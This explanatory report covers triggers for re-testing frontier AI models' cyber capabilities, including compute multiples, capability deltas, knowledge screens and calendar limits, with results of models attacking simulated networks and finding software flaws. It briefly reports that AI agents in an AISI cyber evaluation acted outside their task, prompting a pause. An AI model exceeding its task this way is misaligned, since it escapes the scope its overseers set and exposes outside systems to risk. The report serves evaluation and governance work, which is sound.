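# When to re-test an AI model for dangerous cyber capability: compute increments, capability changes and knowledge tests as triggers

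## Why cyber tests must be repeated, and what can set off a new one

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, and hacking is one of the main ones. In a full cyber evaluation, the model works as an agent with tools to attempt hacking tasks, attack a simulated network or look for flaws in real software, and experts often review what it did. This can take days or weeks, while developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools. They therefore need a re-testing trigger, which is a rule set in advance for which changes to a model or its surroundings require new tests.

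### Why one result does not last

A cyber score applies only to a particular model in a particular set-up. Developers keep changing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, in post-training, which follows the initial large training run. Post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that some developers are trying out a way to deal with these changes. They test a snapshot from partway through training, then use automated checks that later changes stay within bounds. The Forum does not consider these techniques reliable yet.

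Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can change them too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and that the developer cannot recall the copies. The last test that can help prevent misuse is therefore the one before release.

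Even with fixed weights, a model's capability depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. For example, a model that can only write text can describe how to scan a network for open ports, but it needs a tool such as a command line to run the scan. Tools improve after the test, and so does elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same one with later tools. It also notes that users often find better prompting methods soon after a release, and suggests that developers treat a result as valid for a limited time.

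Test results also depend on the inference budget, which is the number of tokens (fragments of words) or turns, or the amount of time or money, that a model may use on one task. Evaluators cap it to limit the cost of testing. Until late 2025 the cap mattered little, because models got stuck early and a larger budget didn't help. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing firm Irregular report that newer models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and AISI has since measured still higher scores at 100 million and above. A customer with a larger budget than the evaluator's can therefore get more out of an unchanged model than the test showed. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept, in its *Safety and Security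 Chapter* (2025), that their assessments should consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model is in use.

### The main tests, from cheap to costly

Multiple-choice tests cost the least to run because a computer grades the answers and they need no expert on hand or secure network. One example is the cyber section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests knowledge that could help an attacker in biology, chemistry or computer security. Such a test serves as a knowledge screen when a developer uses the score to decide whether to run a full cyber evaluation. However, a model may have seen the questions in training, strong models cluster near the top of the scale, and a model that knows how an attack works may not be able to carry one out.

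Capture-the-flag tasks, which hackers also use for training and competition, require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In early 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 such tasks, all kept private so that no solutions could leak into training data. The model solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium tasks and 1 of the 12 hard ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The two sets of tasks differ, so comparing the results gives only a rough sense of the pace of progress. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost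 AISI only about $10 on average.

Each of these tasks isolates one skill. Real intrusions chain dozens of steps across many machines, so evaluators also build simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, one run at 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's slightly older Opus models.

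That range has no active defenders and no penalty for tripping an alarm, which makes it easier than many real targets. Its successor, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). With its cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution. The range also contained a misconfiguration. Even so, the strongest models solved it the first time they were tested on it, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

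The most demanding tests use real software. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives a model a security objective against current, off-the-shelf programs and devices with no planted flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely deployed database system that let it run its own code on the server. Such findings create work, since someone has to report them to the maker and keep the details quiet until a fix exists. Other demanding methods rely on experts, who either probe the model by hand as red-teamers or run controlled trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who do not.

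### What a repeat test costs

The Frontier Model Forum estimates how long each level of testing takes. Comparisons between a new model and an earlier one, which rely mostly on automated benchmarks, take days. Deeper assessments, which check whether a model removes a particular obstacle for attackers, take from a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is close to a level of concern. Unexpected findings and full attack simulations add time. The Forum says the largest simulation studies require so many resources that running them on every model may not be feasible.

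The token bill is a small part of the burden of re-testing. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 96 narrow tasks would cost about $4,800, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. A needless test mainly uses up expert attention, secure test environments and time before a launch.

Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted outside their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Other organisations had similar incidents. A rule that requires hands-on hacking tests after every small update therefore exposes the outside world to some risk each time. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced that it could resume most evaluation activity after a first phase of security work, which included live monitoring of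 tests. During the pause, a developer that relies on outside testers could have met a trigger for re-testing when nobody at AISI was ready to run the riskiest tests.

### Triggers, thresholds and two kinds of error

A re-testing trigger starts a new test, while a capability threshold requires safeguards once tests indicate that a model has reached it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, for example, covers a model that can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when a user supplies only a high-level goal. In practice, the question of restricting a model comes up only after a change to the model triggers re-testing, evaluators run the tests, and the developer compares the results with the threshold. Constantin writes that after the Zero Energy runs, AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

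Thresholds and triggers are easily confused. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists "compute thresholds" next to capability thresholds, although a compute cut-off that only decides which models get tested is a trigger. The EU's code separates the two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must define tiers of risk in advance so that they cannot relax their standards just before a release. They must also run lighter evaluations at suitable "trigger points" during development, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

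A trigger can be more sensitive than a threshold because it commits a developer only to running a test. How sensitive it should be depends on two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous change that doesn't set off a test. For example, under a rule that covers only retraining, a developer might give an already tested model a command line and a much larger inference budget without having to re-test it. A false alarm is a test set off by a harmless change, such as a long training run that improves a model's translations but doesn't change its hacking ability.

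A more sensitive trigger misses fewer dangerous models but causes more unnecessary tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to test too many models, because overlooking a harmful capability has worse consequences than an extra assessment. This advice is sound but leaves out that unnecessary tests are easier to notice than missed ones. An unnecessary test produces a report that finds nothing new, but when a needed test is missed there is no report, and the developer learns of the capability only from a later test or an attack. A company that adjusts its trigger using its own records will therefore see the burden of unnecessary tests but little of the harm from missed ones.

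### Five signals and a calendar

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest signal to obtain because a developer can estimate it before training begins. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers set a compute threshold and do not assess models below it for dangerous capabilities unless they have specialised abilities. Raw compute does not reflect better algorithms, so a rule can instead use effective compute, the compute that a fixed older method would need to reach the same performance. Both measures are indirect, and the Forum cautions in its cyber report that more compute does not always mean more risk.

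A developer can also require a new test after a round of post-training, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, even when the pretraining run is unchanged. The developer then has to judge which rounds count, since few companies could stop for two weeks of testing after each one. The Frontier Model Forum describes research and assessment staff working together to identify likely jumps in capability. They consider whether the company plans a major launch, whether the algorithms have improved markedly and what kinds of input the model can handle.

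Changes in the scaffold or in tool access don't show up in either of those records, so the rule has to name specific events, such as access to a command line or a tenfold rise in the inference budget. According to the Forum, a new ability such as extended reasoning may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower than its predecessors on standard benchmarks, while basic computer use or a longer memory may need none if it adds little to what an attacker could already do. Scaffolds built by customers are a harder problem, because a developer cannot list events that it never sees.

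General capability scores measure a model's abilities more directly than compute does. The developer runs broad benchmarks, such as the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, on the new model and on a reference model, the last model to receive a full cyber evaluation. The difference in scores is the capability delta, and a large enough delta triggers a new test. This method works best when models are far from a dangerous level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that near such a level, a small benchmark gain could correspond to a meaningful step towards dangerous capability. The method also fails when the reference model already scores near the maximum, because the new model has little room to show an improvement. The Forum's cyber report suggests combining signals, using compute to select which models come into scope and a comparison with a reference model to identify which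 of those have materially changed.

A knowledge screen compares models only on cyber questions. It is appealing because it costs almost as little as a general benchmark and seems more closely related to the dangerous capability. Only comparisons across many models can show whether scores on these questions rise in step with hands-on hacking skill.

Elapsed time is a useful backstop because all five signals depend on somebody noticing a change. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers set a timeframe in advance, after which they test more fully regardless of benchmark results. The right interval depends on the pace of progress, which AISI measures with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that models complete with a given reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, as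 quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI found that leaving out any single item kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the strongest models would handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after half a year.

The doubling-time estimate describes successive new models, so it is most useful for predicting how soon a developer's next model will make the last test out of date. Time also matters for a model whose weights don't change, because the tools and elicitation methods used with it improve, but the doubling time doesn't measure that improvement. The estimate is also unstable. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin. A re-testing interval that seemed cautious in November would therefore have seemed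 too long by April.

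## How the triggers work in theory, with numbers

A compute trigger fires when a new model's compute exceeds a set multiple of an earlier model's. What the developer counts as compute and which earlier model it uses for comparison affect the result at least as much as the multiple does, although the multiple gets most of the attention.

### Effective compute

As a formula, the adjustment for better algorithms is a simple product:

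effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Developers measure physical compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed older method. If a newer method trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and the older method would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the newer method's efficiency is 3 and the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

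Developers can estimate efficiency from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as training compute rises. Loss measures the model's error when it predicts text it has not seen. A common form of the law is

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants that the developer fits to data. The developer trains a series of small models with the older method and fits the curve to their losses. It then measures the new model's loss on the same text and reads off how much compute the older method would have needed to reach it. That reading is the new model's effective compute.

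Small errors can change whether the rule triggers a re-test. If α is 0.1, a threefold rise in effective compute lowers the removable part of the loss by 10.4%, and a fourfold rise lowers it by 12.9%. To apply a fourfold threshold, the developer has to detect that difference of 2.5 percentage points after extending the older curve far beyond the small runs that produced it.

Training data also complicates the estimate, because loss on one fixed text is a poor way to compare models trained on different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore compared small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data between 2019 and 2025 increased efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes increased it 3.7-fold. A developer that updated its efficiency figure only for new architectures and optimisers would have missed the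 larger gain. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and 10¹⁹ FLOP is a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier run.

More fundamentally, efficiency may not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to improvements that help more as training runs get larger. Measured progress can then range from none to seemingly unbounded, depending on which older algorithm a developer uses for comparison. A policy should therefore name one older algorithm as the baseline and keep it, because a developer could otherwise bring a model back under the limit by switching baselines.

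### Which model to measure from

Suppose a company re-tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, the multiple in Anthropic's early safety policy. Its next model has twice the physical compute and uses it 1.5 times as efficiently. Effective compute rises threefold, so the rule does not trigger a re-test. If the rule counted only physical compute, the rise would be twofold.

The company then takes another step of the same size. If it measures from the previous release, it again finds a threefold rise and runs no test, but if it measures from the reference model, it finds a ninefold rise and has to test. Measuring from the previous release sets no limit on the total rise. Five such releases would produce a 243-fold rise without one full evaluation.

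The baseline should move only after a full evaluation. If a quick benchmark run were enough to reset it, the drift would return. Even with this rule there is a gap, because a model at 3.9 times the reference goes untested. The ratio is also the wrong comparison for a small model that its developer has specialised in hacking, which may have far less effective compute than a general-purpose reference model. Its ratio would then be below one, and a compute rule could never trigger a test.

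### How long a rule takes to fire

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. Setting that equal to the rule's multiple k gives the waiting time:

t = ln k / ln g

If compute grows tenfold a year, a rule that requires re-testing after each twofold increase triggers a test about every 0.30 years, a fourfold rule every 0.60 years and a sixfold rule every 0.78 years. Tripling the multiple from two to six lengthens the wait only 2.6 times, because the wait is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple.

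Tenfold a year is close to a recent estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the product, 11.25, down to 10. They warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models and that algorithmic gains are roughly two- to sixfold, which together imply 10- to 30-fold growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes post-training in its estimate of algorithmic progress, which is about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that gives about 18-fold.

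| Yearly growth | Twofold rule | Fourfold rule | Sixfold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (physical compute only) | 5.2 months | 10.3 months | 13.4 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
| 18-fold | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 7.4 months |
| 30-fold | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |

The same fourfold rule thus fires about twice as often under the top estimate of effective compute as it does for physical compute. The uncertainty is also wide within a single study. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold algorithmic progress a year. If physical compute also grows fivefold a year, a fourfold rule for effective compute would fire every 3.2 to 7.3 months.

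If compute grows tenfold a year, a rule that requires re-testing after each fourfold increase leaves 7.2 months between tests. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon for cyber tasks would nearly triple in that period. A developer that considers this too much has to pick a smaller multiple or add a calendar limit.

Real growth is also uneven. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from these figures that log-perplexity, a form of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interprets the acceleration as a one-off that occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two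 years of research at once. That interpretation is plausible, and it would mean that the fast rate need not last. Even so, if a developer had based its testing schedule on the slow years, the catch-up would have happened between two scheduled tests.

### Why equal steps can carry unequal danger

A trigger set at a fixed multiple treats every fourfold increase in effective compute alike. But real attacks have many stages, and the attacker usually needs all of them to work. If an attack has ten stages and the model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Suppose, for illustration, that each fourfold increase halves the failure rate at every stage.

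| Fourfold steps taken | Success at each stage | Success of the ten-stage attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 90% | 35% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 78% |

The first step raises a full attack's success rate from almost zero to about one in nine. The second and third steps each add about 25 percentage points to that rate, although the success rate at a single stage rises by only 10 points and then 5. A test of isolated skills would show progress slowing in the range where full attacks become practical.

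Longer chains make the effect stronger. If the steps of AISI's 32-step attack were independent and equally hard, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts would imply a success rate of about 96.3% on each step. Increasing that to 98.9% would raise the full attack's success rate from 30% to 70%.

The formula assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently, which is rarely accurate. How well a model understands the network affects several stages at once, so successes tend to occur together, as do failures. For the same average skill, this clustering makes complete attacks more common than the formula predicts. Retries have an even larger effect. If a model has an 80% chance of success at each stage, one independent retry per stage raises that to 96% and the chance of completing all ten stages from 11% to 66%, provided that a failed attempt does not alert the defender. The developer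 can get this increase without further training by setting the scaffold to allow retries.

The ten-stage example bears on a dispute over "emergence", the sudden appearance of abilities as models grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic and that performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Critics answer that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. In the example, the skill does improve smoothly, but the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to a victim. The article similarly notes that it often matters whether an answer is exactly right.

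Time horizons have a related flaw. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The data covered software tasks in general, and cyber tasks may behave differently, but a developer still cannot assume that equal ratios on any of these scales mark equal changes in what an attacker can do. A more defensible rule would shrink the multiple as test results approach a dangerous threshold, for example from four to two.

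### Putting a price on post-training

Some improvements add almost no training compute, so they barely raise a count of operations. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for these improvements, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute would have produced the same benefit.

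To calculate the gain from an improvement, the evaluator measures the performance of a baseline model trained with compute C and of a model trained with the same compute plus the improvement. The evaluator then estimates C′, the compute the baseline would need to match the improved model. The gain is C′/C. Both models should use their compute optimally, because a badly trained baseline would make the improvement look larger than it is.

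Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases in which a small improved model beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound on the gain from the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (learned numbers), was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

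| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on some benchmarks | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| An agent scaffold (LATS), on coding | over 10 | none | about 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers, on mathematics | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 |
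| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and preferences) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. These figures describe models that are several generations old, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. Their finding that a small amount of compute can produce a large improvement remains useful. A fine-tuning run that uses 1% of the original compute raises the raw compute ratio from 1 to 1.01, but its benefit on some tasks may exceed that of the fourfold compute increase that would trigger a new evaluation under a fourfold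 rule.

A developer might then want to add the compute-equivalent gain of every improvement to its running total. If it used whichever benchmark had improved most, it would test constantly. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a model as capable overall as five times the compute would, and the InstructGPT row shows how much the gain can differ between two benchmarks. A cyber trigger needs gains measured on tasks that resemble hacking. The developer also can't assume that the gains from separate improvements multiply. Davidson and colleagues did not settle how much several improvements yield together or how the gains change with scale. Step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helped bigger models more.

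They suggested a safety buffer, in which developers switch on protections below the capability level they consider hazardous, because later improvements may bring the model up to that level. The same reasoning applies to a re-testing multiple. If a developer can tolerate a 20-fold untested gain and expects users to add a fivefold gain through better tools and prompts, it has to re-test at fourfold.

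### Reinforcement learning, distillation and inference in one number

In 2024 there was a reasonable case for leaving post-training compute out of the count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, so a total that combines pretraining and post-training compute has no empirical basis. Fine-tuning also usually added only about 1% to the total. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so re-measuring the total each time would be impractical.

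Reinforcement learning has undone the second of these arguments. A comment in the forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives an outsider's estimate that compute for reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining compute for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. From the same published losses, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A trigger tied to pretraining loss would have detected almost no change at OpenAI over that whole period.

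In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of the omission for models with public weights by comparing reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models predicted text equally well. Their capability scores rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, an effective-compute figure based on pretraining loss leaves out about half of the progress that a re-testing rule is meant to track.

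Adding the operations together does not solve this. Suppose reinforcement-learning compute grows tenfold, from 5% to 50% of a fixed pretraining budget. Total compute rises only from 1.05 to 1.50 times that budget, a factor of 1.43. A fourfold rule on the total would not trigger a re-test, but a separate rule on reinforcement-learning compute would. Separate counts seem better as long as nobody can reliably say how much pretraining compute a given amount of reinforcement-learning compute is worth.

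Such a rate will be hard to find. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, roughly when reasoning models arrived. But developers scaled up inference and trained models to reason at length during the same months, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, so the contribution of reinforcement learning alone is unclear. One of the four measures in that analysis showed no acceleration. It gave models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. The value of an extra operation therefore depends on what the model practised and how the evaluator tests it.

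Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, also distorts the compute count. Training the student may take little compute, while much of its ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer leaves out the teacher's compute, the count can be too low to trigger a re-test of a strong student. If the developer includes it, even a weak student of a very large teacher gets a high count, which causes a false alarm. The developer can avoid both errors by measuring the student's performance and converting it into effective compute, but that measurement is already a capability test.

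Effective compute covers only training, so a model's figure is the same whether a user spends one dollar or a thousand on a task. Yet AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a higher inference budget raises scores and changes how fast the field appears to advance. A compute-equivalent gain can express this benefit as training compute, but only for one benchmark and one budget, as with the agent scaffold that cost about 80 times more to run. Customers choose the budget, so the developer cannot fix the gain in advance, and a large increase in the budget has to remain a separate trigger.

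### The case for compute, and the replies

Compute still has advantages that no rival signal shares. Heim and Koessler list several, and the most valuable is that compute can be estimated before there is a model to test. The calculation is also simple. One Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week of work at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for the week. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. The count is also hard to game, because using less compute normally produces a weaker model.

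One objection is that compute is a loose proxy for capability. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and in many cases far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This seriously weakens the case for a fixed threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. It weakens the case for a re-testing rule less, because that rule compares a developer's new model with its own earlier one. But it suggests that much of the progress comes from efficiency and post-training, which a count of chips and hours does not include.

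The central difficulty is that a useful re-testing rule needs effective compute, while almost all the advantages Heim and Koessler list apply to physical compute. To calculate effective compute, a developer has to train comparison models, choose an older method to compare against, and measure the new model's loss. An outsider can't check the result from a cloud bill. Heim and Koessler grant that effective compute tracks risk better but is much harder to measure. They also recommend compute only as a first filter for regulators, who have to decide which companies' models deserve scrutiny before they can examine any of them. A developer, by contrast, already has its own model and can run a benchmark in an afternoon.

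A developer could shorten the calculation by tracking loss directly. Effective compute is usually read from a loss curve, so this would remove one source of error. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a shared measure of progress across companies. Mowshowitz objects that scores depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. This matters less for a re-testing rule, because a developer only needs to compare its own models on the same text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which is a problem for both uses.

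Critics also expect developers to adapt. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. That concern is about a cap on development. A re-testing trigger creates a weaker temptation because crossing it only requires a test, but the temptation remains when a launch date is near. A company can also stay below a pretraining multiple without intending to evade the rule, simply because it focuses on post-training, where it expects larger gains.

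Compute may therefore be most useful for planning. If a developer knows months ahead that its next run will use nine times as much compute as the reference model, it can book outside experts and prepare a secure test environment. This notice is useful even when the final decision depends on another signal.

### Combining two triggers

If no single signal is good enough, a developer can use two. Suppose one trigger misses 30% of dangerous changes and fires on 20% of harmless ones, while a second misses 40% and fires on 10%. If the developer tests whenever either fires, a dangerous change goes untested only if both miss it. Assuming their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. A harmless change avoids a test only if neither fires, so the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.90, or 28%.

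The opposite rule, which requires both triggers to fire, cuts false alarms to 2% but raises misses to 58%. A policy can include this rule implicitly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests filtering models by compute before comparing them with a reference model, so a model that doesn't pass the first filter never reaches the second. With errors as large as in this numerical example, more than half of the dangerous changes would go untested.

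The gain from the either-one rule depends heavily on whether the two triggers' misses are independent. Suppose a quarter of all dangerous changes consist of new tools and larger inference budgets, and both triggers respond only to changes in training. Both then miss that entire quarter. If their overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%, their other misses make up 5% and 15% of all dangerous changes. Even if those other misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 26%, only 4 percentage points lower than with the first trigger alone. If the second trigger misses every change that the first one misses, the combined rate stays at 30%.

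The shared blind spot reduces the benefit of a second trigger but not the number of false alarms it adds. If 10 out of 100 changes are dangerous, the first trigger alone catches 7 of them and causes 18 needless tests. Adding an independent second trigger catches 1.8 more dangerous changes on average and causes about 7 more needless tests. With the shared blind spot, the second trigger causes the same 7 needless tests but catches only 0.4 more dangerous changes.

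Two compute measures, or a compute measure and a pretraining-loss measure, are therefore a poor pair, however precise each is. A better partner for compute is a signal that fails for different reasons, such as a rule that triggers a re-test whenever the model gains a new tool. To know how different the reasons are, a developer needs a record of changes that it tested in full whether or not a trigger fired. Otherwise, the data would omit every change that neither trigger flagged.

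## What developers' policies and the law require

A company that writes a re-testing trigger into its policy has to predict which changes to a model will matter, so the written rules reflect what developers expected. Revisions to the policies show which rules developers found too burdensome or too hard to justify. The rules and revisions are weaker evidence of whether a trigger works, since a rule can stay in a policy for years without anyone checking what it would have missed. Most of the rules appear in frontier safety policies, in which developers explain how they will keep severe risks at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

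### Three multiples and a clock

In its first policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to pick up improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, set the compute multiple at two. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, set it at six and added a trigger based on fine-tuning progress.

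Anthropic explained its number by noting that thorough tests take a long time, so training might carry a model past a dangerous level before the results are in. It therefore placed its warning levels below the levels that concerned it, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute, which it called a safety buffer. A model just short of the warning level at one test has just under a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. At the next test, after a fourfold increase, it has at most two-thirds of that amount, so its effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 while the evaluators work.

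This argument justifies making the interval between tests smaller than the buffer, but not the choice of a sixfold buffer. With that buffer, a sixfold interval like Google DeepMind's would leave no margin. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every twofold increase, which would leave a threefold margin.

The buffer also had to cover techniques invented after a test. Anthropic's evaluators were supposed to account for the best fine-tuning, prompting and tools they already knew of, up to 1% of the training cost. The buffer was still thin, because a single fivefold gain could take a model from two-thirds of the dangerous amount to more than three times that amount just before the next test. Most of the improvements in Davidson and colleagues' survey exceeded fivefold. The three-month testing interval limited how long such a gain could go unnoticed.

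For steady growth in effective compute, the three-month interval was the stricter part of the rule. Effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year to quadruple in three months, and current estimates are nearer 10- to 30-fold. The fourfold threshold mattered mainly when a single training run was much larger than the one before.

Anthropic's first policy also said that, for certain risks, evaluators might start with a simple multiple-choice knowledge test and run the thorough evaluation only if the model did well. This saves money if a model with a low score really lacks the dangerous capability, but Anthropic offered no data to support that assumption.

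### How the numbers gave way

After a year of use, Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, keeping the fourfold multiple but lengthening the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic later aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month, so quarterly assessments would take about four months of every year. Under the revised policy, the fourfold multiple triggers a test before six months have passed if effective compute is growing more than 16-fold a year, which is within the range of current estimates.

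Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision, after concluding that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. The policy kept the fourfold interval, although its stated justification had depended on the buffer.

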